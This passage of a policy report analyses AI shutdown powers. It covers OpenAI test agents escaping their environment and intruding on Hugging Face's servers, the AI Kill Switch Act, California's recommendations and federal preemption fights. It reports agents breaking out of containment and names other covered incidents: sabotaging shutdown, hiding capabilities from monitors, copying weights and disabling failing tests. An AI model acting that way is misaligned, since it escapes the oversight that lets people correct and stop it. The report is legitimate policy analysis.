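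Logs also have to go back far enough to investigate an incident. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable, partly to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and acknowledged that this policy had downsides with customers. Thirty days would have been too short for an incident like OpenAI's, because the company traced related behaviour back to at least 12 May, 68 days before the alert that led it to stop the tests. Logs of internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations, so a developer could reasonably keep them for longer.

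The model's weights are evidence too, since investigators may need to rerun the model to understand its behaviour. But every extra copy could be run again or stolen. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Anthropic had proposed a similar approach in 2024 as an alternative to court-ordered deletion under SB 1047.

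### Services that depend on the model

Anthropic's other models remained available during the Fable blackout, so customers could switch to one of them. Switching might make a chatbot's answers slightly worse, but in the hiring tool it could change who gets an interview. The hospital group chose its cut-off of 70 based on the old model, and a replacement might give systematically lower scores. The tool's latest bias audit would also describe results from a model no longer in use.

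The vendor can prepare by testing a fallback model in advance, including for differences between groups, and setting a separate cut-off for it. Otherwise, it is safest to pause automated scoring and have people read the applications. Other customers, such as an electricity company that uses the model to direct repair crews, cannot wait. They need a manual procedure their staff have practised, because in an emergency the developer may have no time to warn them.

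### When to restart

OpenAI first restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, after rebuilding the service affected by the compromise it found on 5 July and fixing the vulnerability it had identified. By 8 July, agents had got out of the test environment again through a different flaw. Fixing the known vulnerability was not enough to justify restarting, because it did not establish whether the agents would look for another way out or whether the environment could contain them if they did.

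OpenAI's later rules are stricter. The company considers each use of a model separately, and approval depends on a restricted environment, network limits, monitoring and review. It did not automatically let even lower-risk cybersecurity tests resume. OpenAI has not made approval depend on any outside body, so its own staff will judge whether the conditions are met.

Outside researchers from the government tested Anthropic's new classifier before the controls were lifted. Anthropic then restored access to a limited group of organisations before the public, which gives a developer a chance to spot problems while few people are exposed. But nobody had said in advance what Anthropic needed to do to get the models back. The company has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is. The draft criteria are how much the bypass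 adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If officials and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about severity using shared criteria.

### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Both events are unusual, and Perez's study gives a broader view of how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news and other reports, which predates both events. It contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently answer them for the other 1,400. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. The figures given earlier are based on the remaining 1,213.

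In 241 of those, or about 20%, something interrupted the system:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Only the last row, which accounts for 13% of the stops, resembles a kill switch in the popular sense. In the rest, a person or institution had to make the decision to stop. This pattern fits the events of June and July, when the hardest problems were deciding whether to act and finding everything that needed to be stopped.

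The share of incidents in which something stopped the system rose with its autonomy, from 18% for ordinary tools to 23% for decision aids and 32% for agents. Perez warns that his classification of autonomy is the least reliable of his descriptive labels, and only 120 of the incidents involved agents.

Some of the results are more reliable than others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in about 80% of cases, but on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed before settling the full set. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were hard, and changed five. There is no agreement figure for whether the missing element was legal or technical, so his finding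 that legal authority was usually missing rests on weaker evidence than the 80% figure for incidents with no stop.

Even that 80% is not an estimate for AI systems in general, because a problem that someone quietly fixes in time is less likely to reach the news, and the study does not count a company's withdrawal of a product after the harm is complete. Most of the incidents involve problems such as deepfakes and misinformation, which have little in common with a frontier developer losing control of an agent.

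### What existing rules require

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop something. He counts thirteen state laws on companion chatbots individually, which lowers the proportion because none of them has a stop requirement. Without them, the figure is seven out of 27. The seven include California's 96-hour licence rule, and the others come from the European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam.

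Only three of the seven provide for stopping a running system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure, but gives no public authority the power to use it. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Vietnam lets its agencies require a temporary suspension when necessary after a serious incident.

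For frontier developers, a different part of the EU act probably matters more. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power concerns the model's availability on the market. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the seven instruments fully specifies how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when they may restart.

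Developers' own policies have a similar gap. Perez found that Anthropic's framework provides for delaying development in some circumstances, OpenAI's for halting further development at its highest risk level, and Google DeepMind's for withholding a model from release. None provides for halting a model that is already running. If these are the frameworks the companies publish under SB 53, California's attorney general could try to enforce any promise to pause development, but the frameworks contain no promise to shut down a model already in use.

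## July to November 2026: proposals to let officials order a shutdown

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it let them decide when to do so unless a court intervened. Two later proposals, neither of which is law, would let a government official decide instead. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. On 18 November, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom recommended a similar power for California.

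The federal bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) links the two events. But the bill's text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The drafters probably didn't know about the breach when they wrote the conditions for a shutdown, and the wording fits the breach poorly.

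### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill is H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its initial thresholds are $100 million of computing power and $500 million in annual revenue from the technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security agency that would run the scheme, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

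CISA would have to consider the cost to small businesses, a company's potential to advance AI capabilities that matter to national security, and how the company makes its model's weights available. CISA could extend the law to a cheap but dangerous model, which SB 1047 could not have reached without new legislation. It could also narrow the law to cover almost nobody.

The bill applies to companies that offer their technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A company that only publishes weights for download may fall outside that wording. Congressman Ted Lieu seems mainly concerned with closed-weight models. In an August television interview, Lieu (2026) argued that the bill should pass that year because advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies.

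A company that used a powerful model only internally would also not be covered, unless it sold another covered system. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it would very likely be covered. Its shutdown duty would then seem to apply to all its systems above the compute threshold, including unreleased ones such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

### The controls a company would have to maintain

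The bill would not impose the shutdown duty directly. It would instruct the Secretary of Homeland Security to impose it by rule within 90 days. The rule would have to require four controls, which would work as follows in the hiring example:

| Control | Effect in the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Stop inference | The model returns no scores to anyone |
| End users' access | The vendor and other customers lose the model, though the developer's own staff might keep it |
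| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | The vendor loses access, or the developer blocks one kind of request from every customer |
| Shut down the technology | Undefined, but presumably at least a complete stop to the model's use |

This list does not include training. SB 1047 expressly required developers to be able to stop a training run, but it is unclear whether "shut down" in the House bill includes stopping one. If a model caused trouble during training, the duty might therefore not apply until someone began using the model.

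The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. The bill itself lists throttling, which means slowing the model or limiting its computing power, only among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. The others include disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. These measures would be valuable additions, since Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone in June partly because it had no quick way to carry out a narrower order.

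CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, but the binding rule would be due in 90. Companies could therefore be required to have a shutdown capability three months before the government explains what a good one looks like.

### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines four kinds:

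| Incident | Must it cause harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No |
| Unintended conduct by the system | Yes: at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| The system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

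The definition of loss of control is very broad and includes, for example, a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that disables a failing test so that its work appears to pass. The company would then have 15 days to report the incident, and the Secretary could issue an order over it, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

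The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident has happened. Under the bill, a "credible risk" of an incident is grounds only for graduated measures under the capability rule. If CISA learned that a model would probably try to copy its own weights that night, the Secretary might have to wait for the attempt before issuing an emergency order.

The bill would not have authorised the June order against Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but nobody alleged that the model had resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, and the bill would not change that power.

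Whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach is less clear. The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test of their hacking ability when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would remove the ambiguity.

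### The order, the appeal and the missing restart

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

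Suppose the Secretary issues an order at noon on Monday, 1 March 2027. The developer has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. If it files at the deadline, CISA has until the following Monday to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The model stays offline in the meantime. The developer also has until 30 April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The developer could presumably ask the court to suspend the order while it considers the case.

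Only the company that received the order can use this procedure. The hiring vendor and the hospital group could lose a service they depend on and would have no right under the bill to challenge the order.

The bill has no restart procedure. It does not make orders expire, set conditions for lifting them or require the Secretary to review them. A developer that fixed the fault in the third week of a shutdown would have missed the 48-hour window for reconsideration and would have to rely on the Secretary choosing to lift the order, or on the court. Anthropic was in a similar position in June.

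### Penalties and state law

The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day, which is large even for a company of this size. After 25 days, penalties could total $500 million, the same as the annual revenue threshold for being covered by the law. Before imposing a penalty, the Secretary would have to hold a hearing and consider the company's good faith, among other things. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

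A company would not be in violation if the fault was trivial or technical and the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception could protect a developer that stopped its main service but overlooked a little-used version, as OpenAI did in July, but it should not protect one that took a month to obey a shutdown order.

The bill contains no preemption clause. It mentions state law only to exempt the information companies submit from state public-records laws. California could therefore require more, including controls over training, as long as developers could comply with both state and federal law. The two would conflict if, for example, a state ordered a company to delete weights that the federal order required it to preserve.

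The bill had not passed by December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors could introduce it again.

### California's September order

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch on 18 September, when he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026), he asked how the state could require a kill switch and outside evaluations of models, and have independent experts verify companies' safety frameworks. He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like the ones that summer.

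According to the article's headline, the order came after Newsom rejected a "tougher law". That phrase refers to SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, not to a new shutdown bill from 2026.

Five days later Newsom named four advisers: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the proposal at that stage as requiring companies to develop an emergency shutoff, but does not mention a state power to order its use. By November the recommendation also included that power.

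### What the November report recommends

The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the four advisers and the Office of Emergency Services. The official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes two linked proposals on shutdown. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models if needed, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

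The word "verified" goes beyond what SB 53 and Illinois's audit require. An outside verifier could ask for the shutdown plan, check who has the authority to carry it out and watch a drill, regardless of what the company's own framework promised. The verifiers would probably come from the organisations that California is preparing to designate under SB 813.

The governor's summary does not name the official who would order a shutdown, the evidence that official would need or the court that could review the order. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that goes awry, which would make it a last resort. But the summary's phrase "immediate shutdown in an emergency" could also describe an order given before the company has had a chance to act.

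Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk managers, objects that "emergency" is a matter of judgement that can't be measured, and makes the same objection to the SAFE AI Act, a separate federal proposal. However, the criticism is based on summaries, and the full California report appears to go further. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research group LawAI, had expected the shutdown section to be "kind of silly" but found that it made useful points about how such powers should work. His comment appears in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of praise chosen by Newsom's office, so it doesn't show how critics received the report.

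In another comment in that collection, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, describes a power to require corrective action as well as issue emergency orders, which would give officials options short of a shutdown. Another comment, from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, supports a recommendation to count any company that spends heavily on AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. That would include well-funded laboratories with little revenue, which the federal bill would not cover.

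The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Unlike a shutdown order, which would respond to a particular emergency, a cap would restrict what a company could build, perhaps long before anything had gone wrong. A company could be well below any cap and still have an agent breaking into someone else's servers.

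### How the two proposals compare

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations, as officially summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident that has already occurred | An emergency; Johnson adds that the company must have refused to act |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA | The state, with no agency named |
| Scope | Systems above the compute threshold, at companies above the revenue threshold; training is not mentioned | Dangerous models; independent testing would cover training, development and deployment |
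| Preparation | Four technical controls, with graduated measures to consider | A containment protocol that someone verifies |
| Review | Reconsideration by CISA, then a federal appeals court | Not specified |
| Restart | No procedure or time limit | Not specified |

The House bill defines the order and the appeal much more precisely than California's recommendations do, as expected of legislation, but California's idea is better on preparation. Under the federal bill, CISA would check a company's compliance after an order, but nobody would be required to test the controls beforehand, so the first real test might come during an emergency.

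### The case for giving officials the power

A developer that stops its model loses revenue immediately, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. If OpenAI had disputed the evidence in July or preferred to wait, Hugging Face would have had to find a court willing to act within hours. An official who receives reports from several companies, and intelligence that none of them can see, may also recognise a danger sooner.

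Supporters of the federal bill sometimes make a weaker argument. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that malfunctions or slips out of human control. That is a good reason to require a shutdown capability, but not a reason to let an official decide when to use it.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein offers a better reason, that the federal government already has the power but lacks rules for using it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his argument that no coherent legal framework governed when, or by what standard, the government could issue an order like the one Anthropic received in June. A statute with defined incidents, a report to Congress and a named court would improve on that.

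But the AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power without restricting the use of export controls. An official who could not prove a covered incident could still use those instead. To get the full benefit of Rozenshtein's argument, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only route to a shutdown, or at least apply its safeguards to export-control orders that have the same effect.

The summer's events only modestly support giving officials the power to order a shutdown. OpenAI did not refuse to stop its models in July, and a federal order would not have helped its staff read the early warnings or find every version. The June dispute with Anthropic is closer to a refusal, though whether officials were right to ask is still contested. No developer is publicly known to have refused that summer to stop a model that was clearly out of control, so the power would be a precaution.

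There is still a case for letting officials order a shutdown. A rule written during a standoff would probably be worse than one written beforehand, and the power should do little harm if officials never use it.

### Mistakes and political misuse

An official can order a stop on bad evidence. Suppose that a week without a model costs its users and developer $100 million, and that the feared attack would cause $10 billion in damage that a shutdown would prevent. With p as the probability that the danger is real, the shutdown is worth its cost if

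p × $10 billion > $100 million

or whenever p is above 1%. This is a strong argument for acting early. It also means that, if officials acted at exactly that probability, 99 out of 100 shutdowns would turn out to have been unnecessary. Businesses would soon stop relying on frontier models, and staff might stop taking the orders seriously.

Narrower measures reduce this problem. If blocking one kind of request cost $10 million and prevented half the damage, it would be worth doing if the probability of that damage were at least 0.2%, and a mistake would cost a tenth as much. The federal bill's proportionality requirement encourages officials to choose such measures, but they can do so only if companies have built the necessary controls. The graduated measures should therefore be compulsory.

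The Washington Examiner's July opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the mandate itself would be dangerous. It opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A switch would be useless if the model could disable it, and a hidden remote control could attract hackers. But the House bill requires the company to have the controls and to obey an order. It does not require a switch inside the model or give the government a button, so company staff would carry out the shutdown and could first check that the order was real.

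The risk of political misuse is a harder objection to answer. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and no judge or independent body would have to approve an order before it took effect. An administration could threaten a company it disliked with a weeks-long shutdown over a minor incident, and the threat might work even if no order were issued, leaving a court nothing to review. The broad definition of loss of control makes such threats easier, because frontier models often do small unintended things.

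The same concern applies in California. Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, used the announcement of the November report to attack President Trump. A future governor could use a shutdown order to look tough on an unpopular company.

Congress or a state could limit the risk of abuse by requiring officials to make a written finding and publish their reasons once it is safe, and by making each order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. Requiring a judge's approval before the first order would protect better against abuse, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare an application. Review within 48 hours of the order seems a reasonable compromise. The House bill gives the company 48 hours to complain but sets no deadline for an independent ruling.

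Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. They also cite a September poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Such fear could help a shutdown law pass, but it could also push an official to order a shutdown before the evidence is good enough.

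### Speech

Millions of people use frontier models to write, research and argue, and an order to shut one down would stop these uses along with the dangerous one. American courts are especially sceptical of government orders that prevent speech in advance. A developer could also argue, as xAI did in the Colorado case, that building a model is itself expressive.

The government would reply that it was responding to conduct, such as a break-in or sabotage of a shutdown control, and not to the model's output. That reply is strong for three of the bill's four controls. It is weaker for the fourth, which suspends an account or pattern of use, because companies would have to be able to suspend anyone whom they or the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law, or even a violation of the company's terms of service.

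Suppose the Secretary identified requests for help organising protests as a "use pattern" likely to break the terms of service. The bill does not clearly require the company to suspend those users without an emergency order. But the company would have to maintain the means to suspend them, and an official could pressure it to do so. Congress could remove most of this problem by deleting the references to ordinary violations of law and terms of service, which have little to do with losing control of an AI system.

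### Dependent services and users in other states

Under the House bill, a developer would notify its users after receiving an order, so the hospital group might learn about the shutdown when its scores stopped arriving. That would be an inconvenience for the hospital group, but an electricity company that used the same model to direct repair crews could have a serious problem. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the capability rule, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat that requirement. It requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

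A better rule would require the official to weigh the effects of the shutdown as well as the danger, and to exempt essential users where that was safe. If a model was attacking other companies from the developer's own servers, the developer might be able to stop the attack and keep serving the electricity company. But if the fault was in the model itself, every exemption would leave part of the danger in place.

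To be useful in most emergencies, a state's shutdown order would have to stop the model everywhere. California could order a developer to cut off users in the state, but that would not stop an agent attacking computers in Ohio. If the order applied everywhere, users in other states would lose a service because of officials they had not elected, and the strictest state would in effect set the rule for the country.

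California has a reasonable case for ordering a shutdown when a developer has its headquarters, staff and servers in the state, because it would be regulating a local business whose failure could hurt people there. The case is weaker against a company based elsewhere that only has customers in California. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and a nationwide shutdown would be a heavy burden. Andrew Freedman, who praised the November report, acknowledged that there would be debates about state and federal power.

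A federal shutdown power would be the natural solution, and Newsom justifies acting on the grounds that the federal government has not created one. Until it does, California could reduce the problem by ordering a nationwide shutdown only when a local one would not work, and by making the order expire soon so that federal officials or a court could take over.

### Becerra's plans and AB 1

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so carrying out the recommendations depends on his successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called them a starting point and promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law", along with independent verification and fuller incident reporting. AVERI had urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

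AB 1, introduced on 7 December, goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act by expressly letting a state agency suspend training as well as use or release. The word "suspend" suggests a temporary measure, but a suspension with no end date could last as long as a ban.

California already has a general procedure for emergency decisions by state agencies, which could supply some of the missing safeguards. As the California Globe explains, an agency may use it only when an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare requires immediate action. The agency may do only what is necessary to avoid that danger, the relief is temporary, and a court can review it. But the procedure does not apply to emergency orders that another law expressly authorizes. If AB 1 gives an agency its own power to suspend models, these limits will apply only if legislators write them into the bill.

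## December 2025 to late 2026: the federal executive's campaign against state AI laws

California can expect federal opposition if it passes AB 1. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from those states and look for federal rules that could override state laws. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A year later, the agencies had missed most of its deadlines, and the order's clearest effect had been on bills that states had not yet passed.

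### What the order tells agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) objects that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate business outside the state. It singles out only Colorado's 2024 anti-discrimination law.

| Instruction | Deadline | What followed |
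|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Set up in January; the department backed xAI against Colorado in April and Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Commerce Department: make states on the list ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Postponed; a September notice left the question open |
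| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until the list appears |
| White House advisers: draft a bill for Congress | None | Legislative framework in March 2026 |

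The Commerce list must include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information. The first category was clearly aimed at Colorado's original law, and the second could cover the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. A shutdown duty fits neither category, so Commerce would need another reason to call it onerous. New York City's bias-audit law may not belong on the list, because the order refers only to state laws.

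The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the bill it asks advisers to draft. The Justice Department can still challenge these laws in court.

### Why the order cannot preempt a state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it binds states only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider certain criminal convictions to comply with an international ruling. Texas refused, and the Court held that the president could not override the state's procedural rules on his own authority. A developer accused of breaking Colorado's AI law therefore could not defend itself by citing Trump's order.

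A federal agency's rule can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make that rule. If Congress told the Commerce Department to set shutdown standards for frontier models, for example, those standards would displace conflicting state rules. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of how much power a statute gives it.

The FCC would have trouble meeting this test. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, and a company that trains a language model does not obviously provide a communications service. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the agency's attempt to block all state net-neutrality rules (rules requiring internet providers to treat traffic equally). The FCC had disclaimed the power to impose such rules, so it could not use that power to stop the states. To displace state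 AI laws, it would first need to establish authority over AI developers. Even a valid FCC standard would cover only reporting and disclosure. It could displace the incident-reporting requirement in California's SB 53, but a duty to build shutdown controls would probably survive.

The FTC's statement is weaker still. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Any preemption would have to come from the FTC Act itself. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's bare assertion that state lawsuits interfered with its regulation of drug labels. A court could treat the FTC's view the same way.

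### Lawsuits and the interstate-commerce argument

The Justice Department can go to court without waiting for any agency. Its most important step so far has been to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement of interest in that case, which gives the court the government's view without making the government a party. Neither case concerns a shutdown duty or a compulsory bias audit. The department created another AI task force in November, but that group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

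The order directs the litigation task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has done nothing, a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause. The argument appeals to frontier developers because a company that trains one model and serves it everywhere may have to apply California's rules to users in Ohio.

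The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or give up a large market. The Court rejected the producers' argument that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

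Two main limits remain. Courts almost always strike down a state law that favours local companies over those from other states. If a law treats them alike, it fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The pork producers lost, but four of the nine justices thought they had alleged a heavy enough burden for their case to continue. A developer with good evidence of nationwide costs would therefore have some chance of winning.

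A duty to maintain a shutdown capability should survive both tests. It would apply equally to developers from any state, and several of the largest are based in California. The controls should cost little compared with training a frontier model, and the local benefit is protection from a catastrophe.

An order to use the shutdown capability is more vulnerable. California has about 39 million of the country's roughly 340 million people, so if use of a model follows population, nearly nine in ten of the Americans cut off by a nationwide shutdown would live in other states. In *Ross*, the Court also distinguished older decisions against laws that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. A California order that stopped a Texas developer from serving a Texas hospital would come close to regulating such a transaction. California could reply that a brief shutdown in a real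 emergency has a very large local benefit, but a court would probably want evidence of the emergency.

New York City's audit rule is much easier to defend. A Chicago company hiring for its Manhattan office must audit the tool it uses for those jobs, but it can use an unaudited tool for jobs in Chicago. If the vendor changes its scoring for every customer because maintaining two versions is expensive, that is a business decision, like an Iowa farmer's decision to convert all his barns. The argument is stronger against a state that applies its discrimination law to applicants elsewhere, as California does in the Workday case. But those applicants rely on what Workday allegedly did at its California headquarters, which connects the state to the dispute.

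Complying with fifty different state rules can be expensive, but that alone doesn't make the rules unconstitutional. Congress can replace them with a single federal rule, while a court would have to find a legal flaw in each law to strike it down.

### The claim that anti-bias laws alter "truthful outputs"

The FTC had to explain when a state AI law conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) came out as a proposal almost four months late. The public had until 31 July to comment, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August.

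*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company therefore misleads its customers if it secretly trains a model towards some other goal, such as correcting "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure must be prominent and lasting, and a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough.

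The FTC would not accept compliance with state law as an excuse. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the agency's central claim, that a state law requiring a company "to deceive its consumers obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Such a law would conflict, but a company can usually obey both laws if disclosure prevents the deception. The hiring vendor from the earlier example could stop deducting points for gaps in employment because the deduction disadvantages women, and tell the hospital group about the change. That would reduce the vendor's risk under discrimination law without deceiving its customer.

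The FTC could fall back on a broader argument that state laws obstruct federal policy because they push companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. Arnold & Porter expects states to contest this, since companies can arguably comply with transparency and anti-discrimination rules and still make honest disclosures.

The word "truthful" also fits some outputs better than others. If a user asks what share of nurses are men, there is a correct answer, and training a model to give a different one would make it less truthful. A hiring score is a prediction of how well someone will do the job. If employment gaps do not predict performance, removing the deduction for them makes the score more accurate. If they do, removing it may make the score less accurate, but discrimination law lets an employer keep a deduction that is job-related and necessary.

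In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), Kevin Moriarty makes the more basic objection that deception law covers what a company claims about its model, not the answers the model gives. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for those systems. The FTC has a stronger case when a company hides a deliberate adjustment. A developer that secretly added five points to every woman's score and sold the model as neutral would have deceived its customers, whatever its motive.

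Colorado is the FTC's main example, although the state had repealed its original law seven weeks earlier. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC believes the replacement has the same defect, because it exposes AI companies to liability for discrimination by their customers. The section the FTC cites mostly divides fault under existing discrimination laws. Title VII, the federal employment discrimination law, puts similar pressure on employers and, if the Workday ruling stands, on some vendors. The FTC Act cannot preempt another federal statute, so the FTC would have to explain why that pressure is acceptable under Title VII but not under Colorado's law.

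The theory hardly applies to the two main duties in this report, bias audits and kill switches. New York City requires an employer to publish a tool's audit results but not to change its scores. Shutting down a model stops its outputs without altering them.

Civil liberties groups opposed the proposal. The ACLU (2026) called it a "thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law", and EPIC (2026) disputed that complying with state AI laws violates Section 5. The proposal could still affect companies before any court considers it. Arnold & Porter warns that the FTC might investigate businesses that fine-tune or deploy a model, as well as the model's developer. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* advises companies to check that their public claims about accuracy match what they train their models to do, and to document their decisions about steering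 those models. A frontier developer that describes its bias adjustments in the documents it gives customers would already be doing much of this.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

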